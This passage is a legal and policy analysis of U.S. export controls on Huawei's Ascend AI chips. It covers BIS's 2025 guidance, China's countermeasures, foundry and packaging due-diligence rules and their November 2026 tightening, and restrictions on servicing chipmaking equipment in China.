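BIS makes one written exception, for parties that obtain a chip "solely for the purpose of technical analysis or evaluation" to determine an individual chip's technical capabilities, such as by destructive testing. It will not take enforcement action against them. A laboratory could buy a 910C, cut it open and measure its dies, and could probably also run performance tests on a working chip.

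The concession covers little of the testing that companies do for money:

- **Production testing.** A packaging and testing company checks each chip so that its customer can sell the good ones. The purpose is to support sales, and the chips arrive in batches.
- **Fault diagnosis.** A repairer who tests a failed chip wants to know why it stopped working, not what it was designed to do. The owner normally wants to use the chip again.
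- **Acceptance testing.** A buyer who runs a new server for a month before paying for it is evaluating the product, but as part of a purchase. The word "solely" probably excludes this, as does the reference to an individual chip.

A customer could stay within the concession by having a laboratory test one chip and report the results before deciding whether to buy. The customer would lose the protection if it put the tested chip into service. The concession protects only the party that obtains the chip, and BIS does not mention the seller or the shipper.

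BIS describes this as a decision about enforcement, so it does not formally authorise the testing. The statement also does not bind the Justice Department, which prosecutes criminal export cases, although a prosecution for conduct that BIS publicly tolerates seems unlikely.

### From "anywhere in the world" to a warning of risk

Tom's Hardware reported that BIS's first announcement said using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violates U.S. export controls. By 19 May the U.S. government had softened the announcement. Lim (2025) reports in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips* that the new version only alerted industry to the risks of using advanced Chinese chips and no longer included the phrase "anywhere in the world".

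The change removed the claim that every use is an offence, but BIS still addressed the guidance to companies "in the United States and abroad". The softer wording is closer to the law, because a chip might have the necessary licences or fall outside the EAR. But a firm deciding whether to accept a repair would still have to find out whether either was true.

### A new control or an old one?

Law firms broadly agree on the guidance's practical effect. Crowell & Moring say it amounts to a prohibition on anyone, American or foreign, using or servicing the chips. Freshfields say BIS is effectively requiring a licence for any use of them, and compare the guidance to an "is informed" letter sent to a whole industry. BIS uses such letters to tell a particular company that a transaction needs a licence. In 2025, for example, it informed Nvidia that it needed one to export H20 chips to China.

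Lichtenbaum makes the same comparison but traces the approach to 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS required permission to send aircraft subject to the EAR to Russia or Belarus. In March 2022 it began publishing lists of aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia without permission, and warned that anyone who serviced them risked violating the EAR. It had identified hundreds by October 2023. A mechanic who repaired a listed aircraft could no longer plausibly claim not to know about the apparent violation. Lichtenbaum regards this as a shift in how BIS used GP10 and thinks the Ascend guidance follows the same logic.

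On this view, BIS published an interpretation of existing rules. GP10 was old, the footnote 1 rule dated from 2020, and a lawyer could have made the same argument in 2024. But few foreign companies had reason to do so, and for them the effect is much like that of a new control, introduced without the public comment period that BIS often provides when it changes its regulations.

In a dispute, BIS would have to prove more under the guidance than under an "is informed" letter. Such a letter creates a licence requirement, so BIS only has to show that the company ignored it. The guidance relies on a ban that depends on a violation, so BIS would need to show that the chip was subject to the EAR and that a violation was connected with it.

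#### Whether a presumption can prove knowledge

Lichtenbaum argues that BIS has effectively satisfied the knowledge requirement by notifying the industry, and that a company may be liable if it cannot show that BIS authorised the chip's production. His point about knowledge is persuasive, because the EAR count awareness of a high probability as knowledge. A multinational with an export compliance department could hardly claim to have missed the guidance. A small workshop that had never heard of BIS would have a better argument that it did not know, unless it had ignored other warning signs.

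The Ascend list identifies chip models, whereas the aircraft lists identified individual aircraft that BIS believed had made particular flights. BIS infers from how such chips are made that each one probably involved a violation. A company could accept that it knew a violation was probable and still argue that its own chip was lawful. Crowell & Moring accepts that companies can overcome the presumption but expects this to be difficult, since Huawei and its factories hold the evidence.

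The outcome could depend on whether the case is administrative or criminal. In an administrative case, BIS has to show that a violation more likely than not occurred, and general evidence about American design software and factory equipment might be enough. In a criminal case, prosecutors would have to prove a wilful violation beyond reasonable doubt. A repairer who relied in good faith on a convincing but false licence document would have a strong defence.

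BIS can avoid these questions by putting a foreign company on the Entity List. Crowell & Moring point out that BIS can do this without finding a breach of U.S. law, if it decides that the company is acting against U.S. national security or foreign policy interests. They compare the effect to a secondary sanction, which penalizes foreigners for dealings that U.S. law does not otherwise govern. Listing may be the greater danger for a foreign repair firm, because the firm would lose American supplies without a trial.

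### China's reply

China's government objected within two days. Associated Press' *China Blasts New U.S. Rule Banning Use of Huawei's Ascend* (2025) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson, He Yongqian, urging the United States to correct its "erroneous practices". The foreign ministry complained of protectionism and bullying on 16 May. Li's *China Urges U.S. to Stop Undercutting Trade Talks with AI Chip Guidance* (2025) reports that after the United States softened the announcement's wording, the commerce ministry still considered it discriminatory in essence and likely to distort the market.

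On 21 May the ministry warned that any organisation or individual implementing the U.S. measures, or helping to do so, may be violating the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War*. The Asia Business Daily's *China Warns of Legal Action for Enforcing U.S. Ban on Huawei Chips* reports that the ministry also promised to monitor how the measures were carried out and to take "resolute action". The ministry argued that the United States was depriving other countries of the right to develop advanced chips and artificial intelligence (China Daily, 2025).

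Article 12 of China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids organisations and individuals to implement, or assist with, discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and companies. A Chinese company harmed by a violation can sue in a Chinese court for compensation and an order to stop it. Huawei could therefore try to bring a case itself, without waiting for the ministry to act.

A year later, on 2 May 2026, the ministry issued a formal order blocking U.S. sanctions on five Chinese companies over Iranian oil (Xing 2026, *Sanctions 2026*). It relied on the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and other legislation, including China's rules against the improper application of foreign laws outside their own territory. The same powers would be available for chips.

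### The conflict for foreign service firms

The two governments' warnings are hardest to reconcile for a company with business in both countries. For example, a Japanese maintenance company that has a Shanghai office and uses American diagnostic software risks a GP10 case or an Entity List entry if it agrees to repair an Ascend server. If it refuses because of the BIS guidance, it risks a lawsuit in China. The Bangkok workshop has an easier choice if it does no business in China, since it would lose only one customer by refusing. A company that works only in China and can manage without U.S. technology has more reason to accept the repair.

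The checks that BIS recommends can add to the problem. BIS wants a company to ask its supplier whether U.S. licences exist, and not to go ahead without a satisfactory answer. A Chinese court could treat the company's letter, followed by a refusal to go ahead, as evidence that the company was implementing a U.S. measure. If the company does not ask, BIS could say it deliberately avoided learning the facts.

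Lichtenbaum advises firms to find out whether their customers have these chips and to get confirmation that any use complies with the EAR. This is sensible advice for an American company, but a Chinese customer may be unwilling to confirm this, because that would mean acknowledging U.S. authority over a Chinese chip. The American company could still decline a job for a genuine commercial reason, such as a lack of trained engineers or spare parts, though that explanation would be less convincing if it had serviced similar equipment until 12 May 2025.

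### Malaysia and Egypt

The guidance's political effect first became public in Malaysia. On 19 May 2025 its deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that a national AI programme would run on Ascend chips. The next day David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, shared reports of the speech to justify dropping the AI Diffusion rule. Teo's office then retracted her remarks about Huawei. Lim reported that Huawei told Fortune it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had not bought any. GP10 covers ordering and buying as well as using, so a signed order could have raised a GP10 issue before any chip arrived, but no such order has become public.

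The plan returned in a larger form. On 7 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was seriously considering Huawei hardware for a state AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million). The report, which The Business Times carried as *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*, identified the chip as the 910C, one of the three that BIS had named. One person familiar with the discussions said the government regarded the decision as purely commercial. Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, noted that nobody had signed anything and that no government had yet tested the guidance by openly refusing to follow it.

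*말레이시아, 美 경고에도 화웨이 AI 칩 채택 검토*, a Korean account of the same report by 최, adds the government's reasons. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim wanted to keep sensitive state data under Malaysian control and was uneasy about the U.S. CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that U.S. companies hold abroad. Malaysia had reportedly chosen the state-linked operator Telekom Malaysia to lead the project, and it already worked closely with Huawei. U.S. officials objected to Malaysia processing other governments' intelligence on Huawei equipment. Malaysian security officials planned to visit Washington later in September, and the government was considering another tender that would give Nvidia and other American companies a more direct role.

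If Malaysia went ahead, Telekom Malaysia and its contractors would be more exposed to U.S. action than the ministers who chose the chips, because BIS can put a company on the Entity List or cut off its supplies far more easily than it can punish a friendly government. The contractors that install, cool and maintain the servers would each need to decide whether their work counted as servicing Ascend chips.

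Washington can also put pressure on Malaysia without using GP10. Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required a licence to send advanced U.S. chips to Malaysia, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States that meet reporting requirements. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that on 25 November Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" when asked about the new rules. He was talking about Nvidia chips, so his remark does not settle the Huawei question. But data centre and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, and many will need American chips, which gives the government a strong reason to avoid provoking BIS.

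*华为投标埃及算力中心项目 据报已引起华盛顿警觉*, from the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, reports that Huawei also bid in 2026 to supply Egypt with 1,408 Ascend 950 chips for training AI models. Huawei offered another 600 chips, either the 950 or the older 910B, to run finished models. The U.S. government responded by approaching Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about a rival bid. It also warned that using Huawei's AI chips without U.S. approval could have legal consequences, according to 최 in *중화웨이, 이집트에 최첨단 AI 칩 2천개 공급 제안*. The warning evidently covered the 950, although BIS had not added it to the list.

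### Enforcement up to December 2026

News coverage up to December 2026 shows no enforcement case against anyone for using or servicing an Ascend chip, no licence or waiver for such work, and no updated list of chips. By contrast, BIS issued orders denying export privileges to Russian airlines, including Aeroflot, within weeks of publishing its first list of Russian aircraft.

One likely reason is that there have been few cases to bring outside China. Lianhe Zaobao reported that the Egyptian contract could be the first known export of Ascend accelerators, after more than a year of attempts by Huawei. Some companies abroad used Huawei's AI hardware earlier, including, according to Tom's Hardware, G42 in the United Arab Emirates, which later cut ties with Huawei. But that equipment may have contained the original 910, which BIS's reasoning does not cover.

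There are many more possible cases inside China. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly runs its models on Ascend chips, which would require U.S. permission under BIS's reasoning. But BIS cannot easily gather evidence in China, and a prosecution would anger Beijing, which had already accused Washington of undermining a trade agreement by issuing the guidance.

The guidance may also have deterred companies from buying or repairing the chips. This is hard to measure, because a workshop that turns away a server has no reason to announce it. The Malaysian retraction fits this explanation, but Malaysia's renewed interest sixteen months later suggests that any deterrent effect was temporary. Huawei's limited production and the performance gap with Nvidia could also explain much of the lack of foreign sales.

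## TSMC-made dies in Ascend chips and the checks on foundries and test firms

In its May 2025 guidance, BIS inferred from general manufacturing practice that the production of each Ascend chip probably broke U.S. law. There is also physical evidence for many 910B and 910C chips. Analysts who took them apart found computing dies made by TSMC, which had stopped taking Huawei's orders in 2020 but had made the dies for another customer. In January 2025, BIS changed the checks that foundries, and the companies that package and test their chips, must make before shipping.

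### The Sophgo orders

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that dismantles chips to study them, found that TSMC had made the main computing die in the Ascend 910B. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote in a letter to BIS on 6 August 2026 that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC as if they were for its own products, and then diverted them to Huawei. He called Sophgo a front company for Huawei. Sophgo has denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

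Moolenaar puts the number of dies in the "millions", citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, and a rough calculation supports that figure. A 7-nanometre wafer probably cost about $10,000 at the time and would hold about 80 dies the size of the 910B's, which outside analysts estimate at about 665 square millimetres. On those assumptions, $500 million bought 50,000 wafers, or about four million dies, some of them defective. Each 910C uses two dies, so two million good ones would be enough for a million 910Cs.

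A year later TechInsights examined several samples of the 910C and again concluded that TSMC had made the dies. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the samples also contained components from Samsung and SK Hynix, and that the high-bandwidth memory was an older generation. Moolenaar dates the 910C discovery to October 2024 as well, but Bloomberg reported it in October 2025.

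For someone deciding whether to repair one of these chips, the TSMC dies are much stronger evidence of a violation than the Korean memory. TSMC made the dies years after the footnote 1 rule took effect, and no licence for them has become public. The memory may have left South Korea lawfully, because BIS introduced its specific controls on high-bandwidth memory only in December 2024. An earlier sale could still have broken the footnote 1 rule, depending on what the seller knew about the buyer.

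TSMC could still be liable even though Sophgo deceived it. Sophgo is Chinese, and from November 2023 any chip above the 3A090.a threshold needed a licence to go to China, whoever ordered it. BIS can also impose civil penalties for export violations without proving that the exporter knew about them.

TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and, according to Moolenaar, cut ties with other firms over similar concerns. In November 2024 the U.S. government reportedly told TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo and other companies in China and Singapore to the Entity List.

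Moolenaar wrote that TSMC faced a potential penalty of $1 billion. That figure is consistent with the law, which allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transactions, because the wafers were worth about $500 million. In August 2026, almost two years after the first teardown, he still called the penalty "potential".

### Why the earlier checks failed

Before 2025, a foundry largely had to rely on its customer's description of a chip. BIS had published a warning sign, Red Flag 19, in October 2023. It told manufacturers to investigate if a product would contain more than 50 billion transistors together with high-bandwidth memory. In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the agency explained why this was not enough:

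- Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can still meet the 3A090 thresholds, so the red flag gave foundries no help with them.
- A customer could order a die just below the limit and pay another company to combine several in one package.
- Contracts could forbid a foundry to analyse the customer's design file, and it is hard to work out a chip's performance from the file anyway.

A foundry that shipped unpackaged wafers was especially poorly placed to spot the warning sign, because the sign depended partly on memory added later, which the foundry would never see.

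BIS therefore based the new checks on two facts that are harder to disguise. The foundry always knows which manufacturing process it used, and the packaging company can find out roughly how many transistors are in the package.

### The presumption

The foundry due diligence rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. It covers front-end fabricators such as TSMC, which make the circuits on the wafer, and outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs), which cut up the wafer, then package and test the dies for other chip companies.

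The rule applies to logic chips made with a process of 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, which nearly all modern processors use. Before exporting, re-exporting or transferring such a chip, a foundry or an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) must presume that it falls under ECCN 3A090.a and is meant for data centres.

The second half of the presumption, about data centres, stops a customer from avoiding the controls just by claiming that a fast chip is for game consoles. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is outside 3A090 altogether if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres.

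BIS set the line at 16/14 nanometres because it is easy to check, although most chips on the covered side, such as those used in phones and televisions, fall far below the 3A090 thresholds. Under the presumption, a foundry must treat all of these chips as AI accelerators until a credible party shows otherwise.

The presumption applies only to foundries and OSATs. A distributor or server repair shop may still classify a chip by its actual performance. The presumption also does not cover items that companies classify as computers or certain computer assemblies, so it mainly affects wafers and chips moving from a foundry to a designer or packaging company.

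### Who can vouch for a chip

A foundry or OSAT can overcome the presumption with a statement from one of four sources. The customer's own assurance is enough only if the customer belongs to one of the two groups of designers in the table.

| Who makes the statement | What it must show | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | TPP and performance density are outside 3A090.a | BIS has vetted the company and put it on a public list |
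| Authorised designer | The same | The company is based in Taiwan or an eligible country, has no Chinese parent and lets the foundry report on it to BIS |
| Foundry | The finished package is below the transistor limit | The foundry does the packaging itself, outside China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries |
| Approved OSAT | The finished package is below the transistor limit | The OSAT is on BIS's list and does the packaging |

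BIS's original list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Taiwan's MediaTek and Germany's Infineon. The list of approved OSATs had 24, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and Malaysia's KESM Industries. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) notes that no equivalent list exists for foundries, which is why any foundry can vouch for a chip that it packages itself in an eligible place.

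#### Authorised designers

Authorised status was meant as a transitional arrangement for designers that BIS had not yet vetted. A designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5, which together include most U.S. allies, such as Japan, South Korea and Germany. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent can be located in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS expected the eligible countries to account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so most business could continue without licences.

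In return, the foundry sends BIS a quarterly report of the products and quantities it has sold to each authorised designer. It also completes a questionnaire about the designer. Some questions are simple checks for a shell company, such as whether the designer lacks a website or has a phone number that doesn't match its address. Others ask whether its senior managers or technical leaders overlap with a listed company, whether it has a parent or subsidiary based in China, and whether the designer is overpaying. An unresolved "yes" is a red flag.

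These checks would catch a crude front company. But an authorised designer can vouch for its own chip with a data sheet, even though the U.S. government has not vetted the designer. A front company in Taiwan or Germany with a real office and a plausible business would be more likely to pass than one based in China, unless its owners could be traced. BIS accepted this risk partly because it thought companies in these places were less likely to lie to foundries.

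After 13 April 2026, a designer was due to need an application for approved status to be treated as authorised, and would lose its interim status 180 days after applying. Days before the deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026, giving designers more time to apply and BIS more time to process the applications. A designer that applied on the last day could keep its interim status until 29 June 2027.

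#### The transistor count

A foundry or approved OSAT can also overcome the presumption by attesting that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for shipments completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The text includes no higher limit for 2028, which looks like an oversight.

The company counts every advanced logic die in the package and adds the results together, so a customer cannot stay below the limit by splitting a processor into several dies and packaging them together. For each die, the simplest calculation is:

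approximate transistor count = transistors per square millimetre for the process × area of the die

This estimate uses the greatest density the process allows, so it is usually too high. If it is still under the limit, the company needs to do nothing more. In a borderline case, the company can use standard design software to estimate the count from the customer's layout file.

At a typical 7-nanometre density of about 90 million transistors per square millimetre, a die reaches the 30-billion-transistor limit at about 333 square millimetres. The 910B's die is twice that size, so it would have about 60 billion. Had the rule existed in 2023, TSMC could not have relied on a false data sheet to send Sophgo the dies, because Sophgo could not have qualified as an approved or authorised designer and the die would have exceeded the limit.

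A 16-nanometre process fits only about 30 million transistors per square millimetre. Even the largest die that a standard lithography machine can print, about 858 square millimetres, would contain only about 26 billion. Any single-die chip made this way therefore stayed under the transistor limit, whoever had designed it, which allowed many ordinary chips for Chinese customers to keep shipping after January 2025.

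One paragraph of the rule contains a drafting mistake. Read literally, it requires foundries to presume that a chip is controlled if its transistor count is below 30 billion, the reverse of the test in the preceding paragraphs. BIS clearly meant above 30 billion, since its accompanying explanation refers to chips "exceeding" the limit.

### What an OSAT puts its name to

An approved OSAT attests that the packaged chip has fewer transistors than the limit and, if the company relies on a higher limit, that the package contains no high-bandwidth memory. It does not have to state the chip's computing speed, buyer or intended use, but it still has its usual duties on those points. An accurate transistor count would therefore not excuse it for ignoring signs that Huawei was the real customer.

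The attestation must also come from the company that packages the chip. A firm that only tests wafers does not control what goes into the final package, so it cannot attest to the contents even if it is on BIS's list. It needs a statement from the foundry or approved OSAT that will package the chip.

Approved status gives the U.S. government more access to a foreign factory than it normally has. An applicant must describe its ownership and any relationship with a government or military organisation, and list the advanced chips it expects to handle. Someone with authority to bind the company must sign a certificate of compliance, and the company must agree to on-site reviews by U.S. officials. A committee of several government departments decides on the application, and BIS can later suspend or revoke the status. A company cannot apply if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China.

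BIS estimated that the rule would add 375 licence applications a year. The industry makes billions of chips, so the low estimate reflects how heavily BIS relied on designers and packaging companies to clear low-risk chips without its involvement.

### Was the rule still in force?

The foundry rule told companies which chips to treat as 3A090.a but did not itself say where such chips needed a licence to go. The worldwide licence requirement that it relied on came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had issued a few days earlier. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, foundries had two ways to interpret the announcement:

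- The worldwide requirement still applied to foundries and OSATs, because BIS had not withdrawn the foundry rule.
- The worldwide requirement had lapsed with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. A foundry would still have to presume that a chip was a 3A090.a chip, but could send it without a licence to an unvetted designer in, say, Singapore.

The second interpretation would have made it much easier to repeat the Sophgo scheme through a company outside China. Its main weakness was that BIS continued to administer the foundry rule. When BIS extended the deadline for authorised designers in April 2026, it described the rule as imposing presumptions on foundries and OSATs and also cited the worldwide requirement. An agency is unlikely to give companies eight more months to apply for a status under a rule it has abandoned. But the notice changed only the deadline and did not directly address the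 doubt.

BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed the separate licence requirement for chips going to Chinese-owned companies abroad. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said the guidance left a second loophole open because foundries were no longer required to make the additional checks. TSMC declined to comment, according to Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026).

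In his letter, Moolenaar was more cautious than McGuire. He called the situation an ambiguity and wrote that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule throughout. Many companies already thought the worldwide requirement was still in effect. He worried that the rest of the industry might adopt the other interpretation, or that a company might use it as a defence in a future enforcement case.

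He suggested that BIS either issue a short clarification, as it had on 31 May, or formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and re-establish a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and OSATs. He also asked BIS to brief the committee's staff by 31 August on its plans and any diversion it had found. The committee published most of the letter on 10 August in *Moolenaar: AI Chipmaker End-User Restrictions Undermined by Loopholes*.

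The letter does not identify any chip that was diverted through the gap, so the evidence of actual harm is weak. However, such a diversion would be hard to detect. The Sophgo orders came to light only after a laboratory teardown.

### The change of 19 November 2026

BIS did something close to Moolenaar's second suggestion. Its November 2026 rule ended the argument over whether the checks were in force. The rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule but kept a worldwide licence requirement for foundries and OSATs that handle 3A090.a chips, or chips they must presume to be 3A090.a, from designers that are neither approved nor authorised.

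The same rule made the checks stricter. According to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), designers that are located in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or whose ultimate parent is, can no longer overcome the presumption unless they are approved or authorised. BIS uses these groups for countries that raise concerns over national security, missile technology or arms embargoes, and they include China. A low transistor count no longer helps these designers, whether the count comes from a foundry or an approved OSAT.

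| Designer | Before 19 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, such as Nvidia or MediaTek | Its own data sheet is enough | No change |
| Authorised, such as a qualifying South Korean start-up | Its own data sheet is enough, with quarterly reports | No change while the status lasts |
| Israeli, not approved | A transistor count is enough | Needs BIS's approval, or a licence for the shipment |
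| Chinese, or with a Chinese parent | A transistor count is enough | Needs a licence for the shipment; cannot become approved |

Israeli designers are the most conspicuous of the affected companies from friendly countries. Holland & Knight notes that they cannot become authorised because Israel is outside Country Groups A:1 and A:5, and it expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved. They can apply for approval, but their chips may be held up in the meantime.

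The position of designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil is less clear. BIS's summary describes the affected designers as those in destinations that face a licence requirement for advanced AI chips, and the same rule added these five countries to those destinations. But they are not in the D:1, D:4 and D:5 groups that The Vanguard USA lists. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms only that the options now depend on the location of the designer or its parent's headquarters. Until BIS explains the difference, an OSAT with a Singaporean customer would be wise to ask BIS before relying on a count.

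Within days, TSMC put several shipments for Chinese and non-Chinese designers on hold while it checked their compliance, according to a Nikkei Asia report that Tom's Hardware relayed on 22 November. TSMC has not confirmed this, and the number of shipments is unclear from the coverage. A person quoted in the report said the rule went far beyond data centre chips, to processors for smartphones and self-driving cars, and would hit start-ups in many Asian countries. That is plausible, because the rule presumes chips are controlled based on their manufacturing process, and these products use the same processes as accelerators.

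For packaging companies, the change removes much of the commercial value of being on BIS's list. Electronic Times, a South Korean technology newspaper, reported on 17 November that the U.S. government had sharply reduced the "fast track" that approved OSATs offered to designers in third countries. It said the aim was to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies abroad, and warned that Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packaging firms could suffer. At least six of the 24 original approved OSATs are South Korean, including Samsung, Nepes and SFA Semicon.

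The rule makes fraud harder for a customer with a declared Chinese address or parent, because the foundry no longer has to decide whether that customer's chip is harmless. It does less to stop a company in an eligible country that hides its owner. Such a company can still present itself as an authorised designer, and BIS has to rely on the foundry's questions to expose it.

### One wafer in Penang

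Suppose a Shanghai company that is not on any U.S. list designs a processor for televisions. A foundry in Taiwan makes it with a 12-nanometre process and sends the wafers to a firm in Penang, Malaysia, for testing and packaging. Each die measures 80 square millimetres and, at 30 million transistors per square millimetre, has about 2.4 billion transistors, less than a tenth of the limit. The Penang firm is an approved OSAT, but the Shanghai company is neither approved nor authorised.

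In October 2026 the job would have been routine. The Penang firm would have calculated the transistor count and attested to the foundry that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. With that attestation, the foundry could have sent the wafers to Malaysia, and the Penang firm could have sent the packaged chips to Shanghai, without a 3A090 licence. Both firms would still have had to check that no listed company was behind the order.

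If the Penang firm had not been on BIS's list, its count would have had no legal effect, even if it was accurate. The foundry could have packaged the chips itself or sent them to an approved competitor. The Penang firm could still have tested the wafers before packaging, relying on a statement about the finished package from whichever company packaged the chips.

In December 2026 the count is the same, but it no longer overcomes the presumption. The Penang firm must treat a television chip as a data centre accelerator because the chip's designer is in Shanghai. The licence requirement is worldwide, so the firm needs a licence to send the chips to China, return the wafers to Taiwan or hand them to another company in Malaysia. A licence exception for sending chips abroad for manufacturing survived the November rule, according to Morrison Foerster. But in 2025 BIS limited the exception, for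 3A090.a chips, to those from approved or authorised designers.

If a test firm already has wafers that the foundry lawfully sent before 19 November, it can probably finish testing them, because testing alone is not an export or a transfer, but it cannot ship them. If the foundry sent the wafers later without a licence and the firm knows this, General Prohibition 10 applies even to testing or storing them.

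The November rule also gives some shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive under the old terms. This may cover packaged chips that were on a ship to Shanghai on 19 November, but almost certainly not wafers still at a test firm in Penang. The firm can apply for a licence with evidence of the chip's real performance, which should be easy to provide for a television processor. But the designer may have to wait for its chips while BIS considers the application, and the Penang firm cannot speed this up by certifying the transistor count.

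## Servicing the machines that make and test Ascend chips

Since TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, Huawei has had to get new Ascend dies from factories (fabs) in China, mainly those of Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the country's largest chipmaker. These fabs depend on foreign machines. McGuire (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Protecting the Foundation* that five companies hold 80 to 85 per cent of the world market for such machines: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. U.S. law restricts maintenance by the three American companies far more than maintenance by the other two.

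### What the machines need from their makers

ASML's scanners print circuit patterns on silicon wafers with light. Its most advanced models use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and the Dutch government has kept those out of China since 2019. Chinese fabs use older immersion machines that use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). To make advanced chips with them, a fab exposes the same wafer several times, and each exposure has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres. A scanner that has drifted slightly out of adjustment may keep running but produce more defective chips.

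Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, from December 2026, reports that industry insiders put the yield, the share of usable chips on a wafer, at about 40 per cent when chips are made with repeated exposures, compared with the usual 80 per cent. At that yield, a wafer that holds 80 Ascend dies would give 32 good ones. If poor maintenance cut the yield to 30 per cent, the fab would lose a quarter of its output even if every machine kept running. A breakdown would also do more harm than in an ordinary fab, because repeated exposures take up more scanner time per wafer.

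Toolmakers prevent these losses by replacing worn parts, updating software and keeping field engineers at the customer's fab. They can also upgrade installed machines. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, notes that chipmakers use ASML's support to improve performance and limit interruptions.

McGuire, a former U.S. official who wants tighter controls, says China "likely could not continue to operate its DUV lithography machines" without ASML's servicing, but he does not estimate how long they would last. A partial test came after October 2022, when American toolmakers stopped supporting China's advanced fabs. SMIC's most advanced fab kept making 7-nanometre chips and expanded its capacity. McGuire attributes this to continued Dutch and Japanese supplies and maintenance, which is plausible, but SMIC must also have found some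 way to keep its American machines running. Lithography machines would probably be harder to maintain without their manufacturers' help, since only Dutch and Japanese companies make the immersion machines that advanced chips require.

### The U.S.-person rule

BIS put the rule on support by U.S. persons into effect on 12 October 2022. The rule appears in § 744.6 of the EAR and covers installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing machines, as well as delivering them. It fills a gap left by controls on goods, because it applies to machines and parts that are not themselves subject to the EAR. The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, the online edition of the regulations as of August 2026, lists three situations in which a U.S. person needs a licence:

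- The item will help to develop or produce chips at a Chinese-owned fab in China that the person knows makes "advanced-node" chips. For processors, this means a process of 16/14 nanometres or below, or non-planar transistors, so SMIC's 7-nanometre lines qualify.
- The item is on the control list for chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology, and the person does not know whether the fab makes advanced chips.
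- The item is one of the most sensitive machines, whatever the customer plans to do with it. For servicing, however, this applies only at a fab that makes advanced chips.

An American technician may repair a foreign machine at a Chinese fab that makes only older chips, if no other control applies. BIS expects the technician's employer to investigate first, using public information, market data and statements from the customer.

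No licence exception is available. BIS normally reviews applications under a presumption of denial, but it reviews them case by case if an uncontrolled item could do the same job. An American supplier could therefore cite an equivalent Japanese part as a reason for approval, although BIS could still refuse.

The original rule caused trouble for foreign toolmakers that employed Americans. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) amended it, and the current text excludes individual Americans whose employer is headquartered in the United States or in Country Group A:5 or A:6. These groups include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. The exclusion does not apply if a Chinese company owns a majority of the employer.

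Under this rule, an American citizen employed by ASML can now repair a scanner at SMIC without a licence, but she would need one to do the same work for a Chinese maintenance company. The same test applies to freelancers, who are excluded from the licence requirement when they work for a Dutch client but not when they work for a Chinese one. The exclusion covers only individuals, so it does not help Lam Research, which is itself a U.S. person.

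### Parts, software and the December 2024 exemptions

American-made parts remain subject to the EAR anywhere in the world, so the controls on goods apply to them. Under BIS's § 744.23 (*"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*), a supplier needs a licence to send any such part, even a pump seal, to a fab in China that it knows makes advanced chips. If the supplier does not know what the fab makes, it needs a licence only for listed chipmaking items.

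BIS excluded fabs with a footnote 5 designation from this part of § 744.23 because their Entity List entries already impose a licence requirement.

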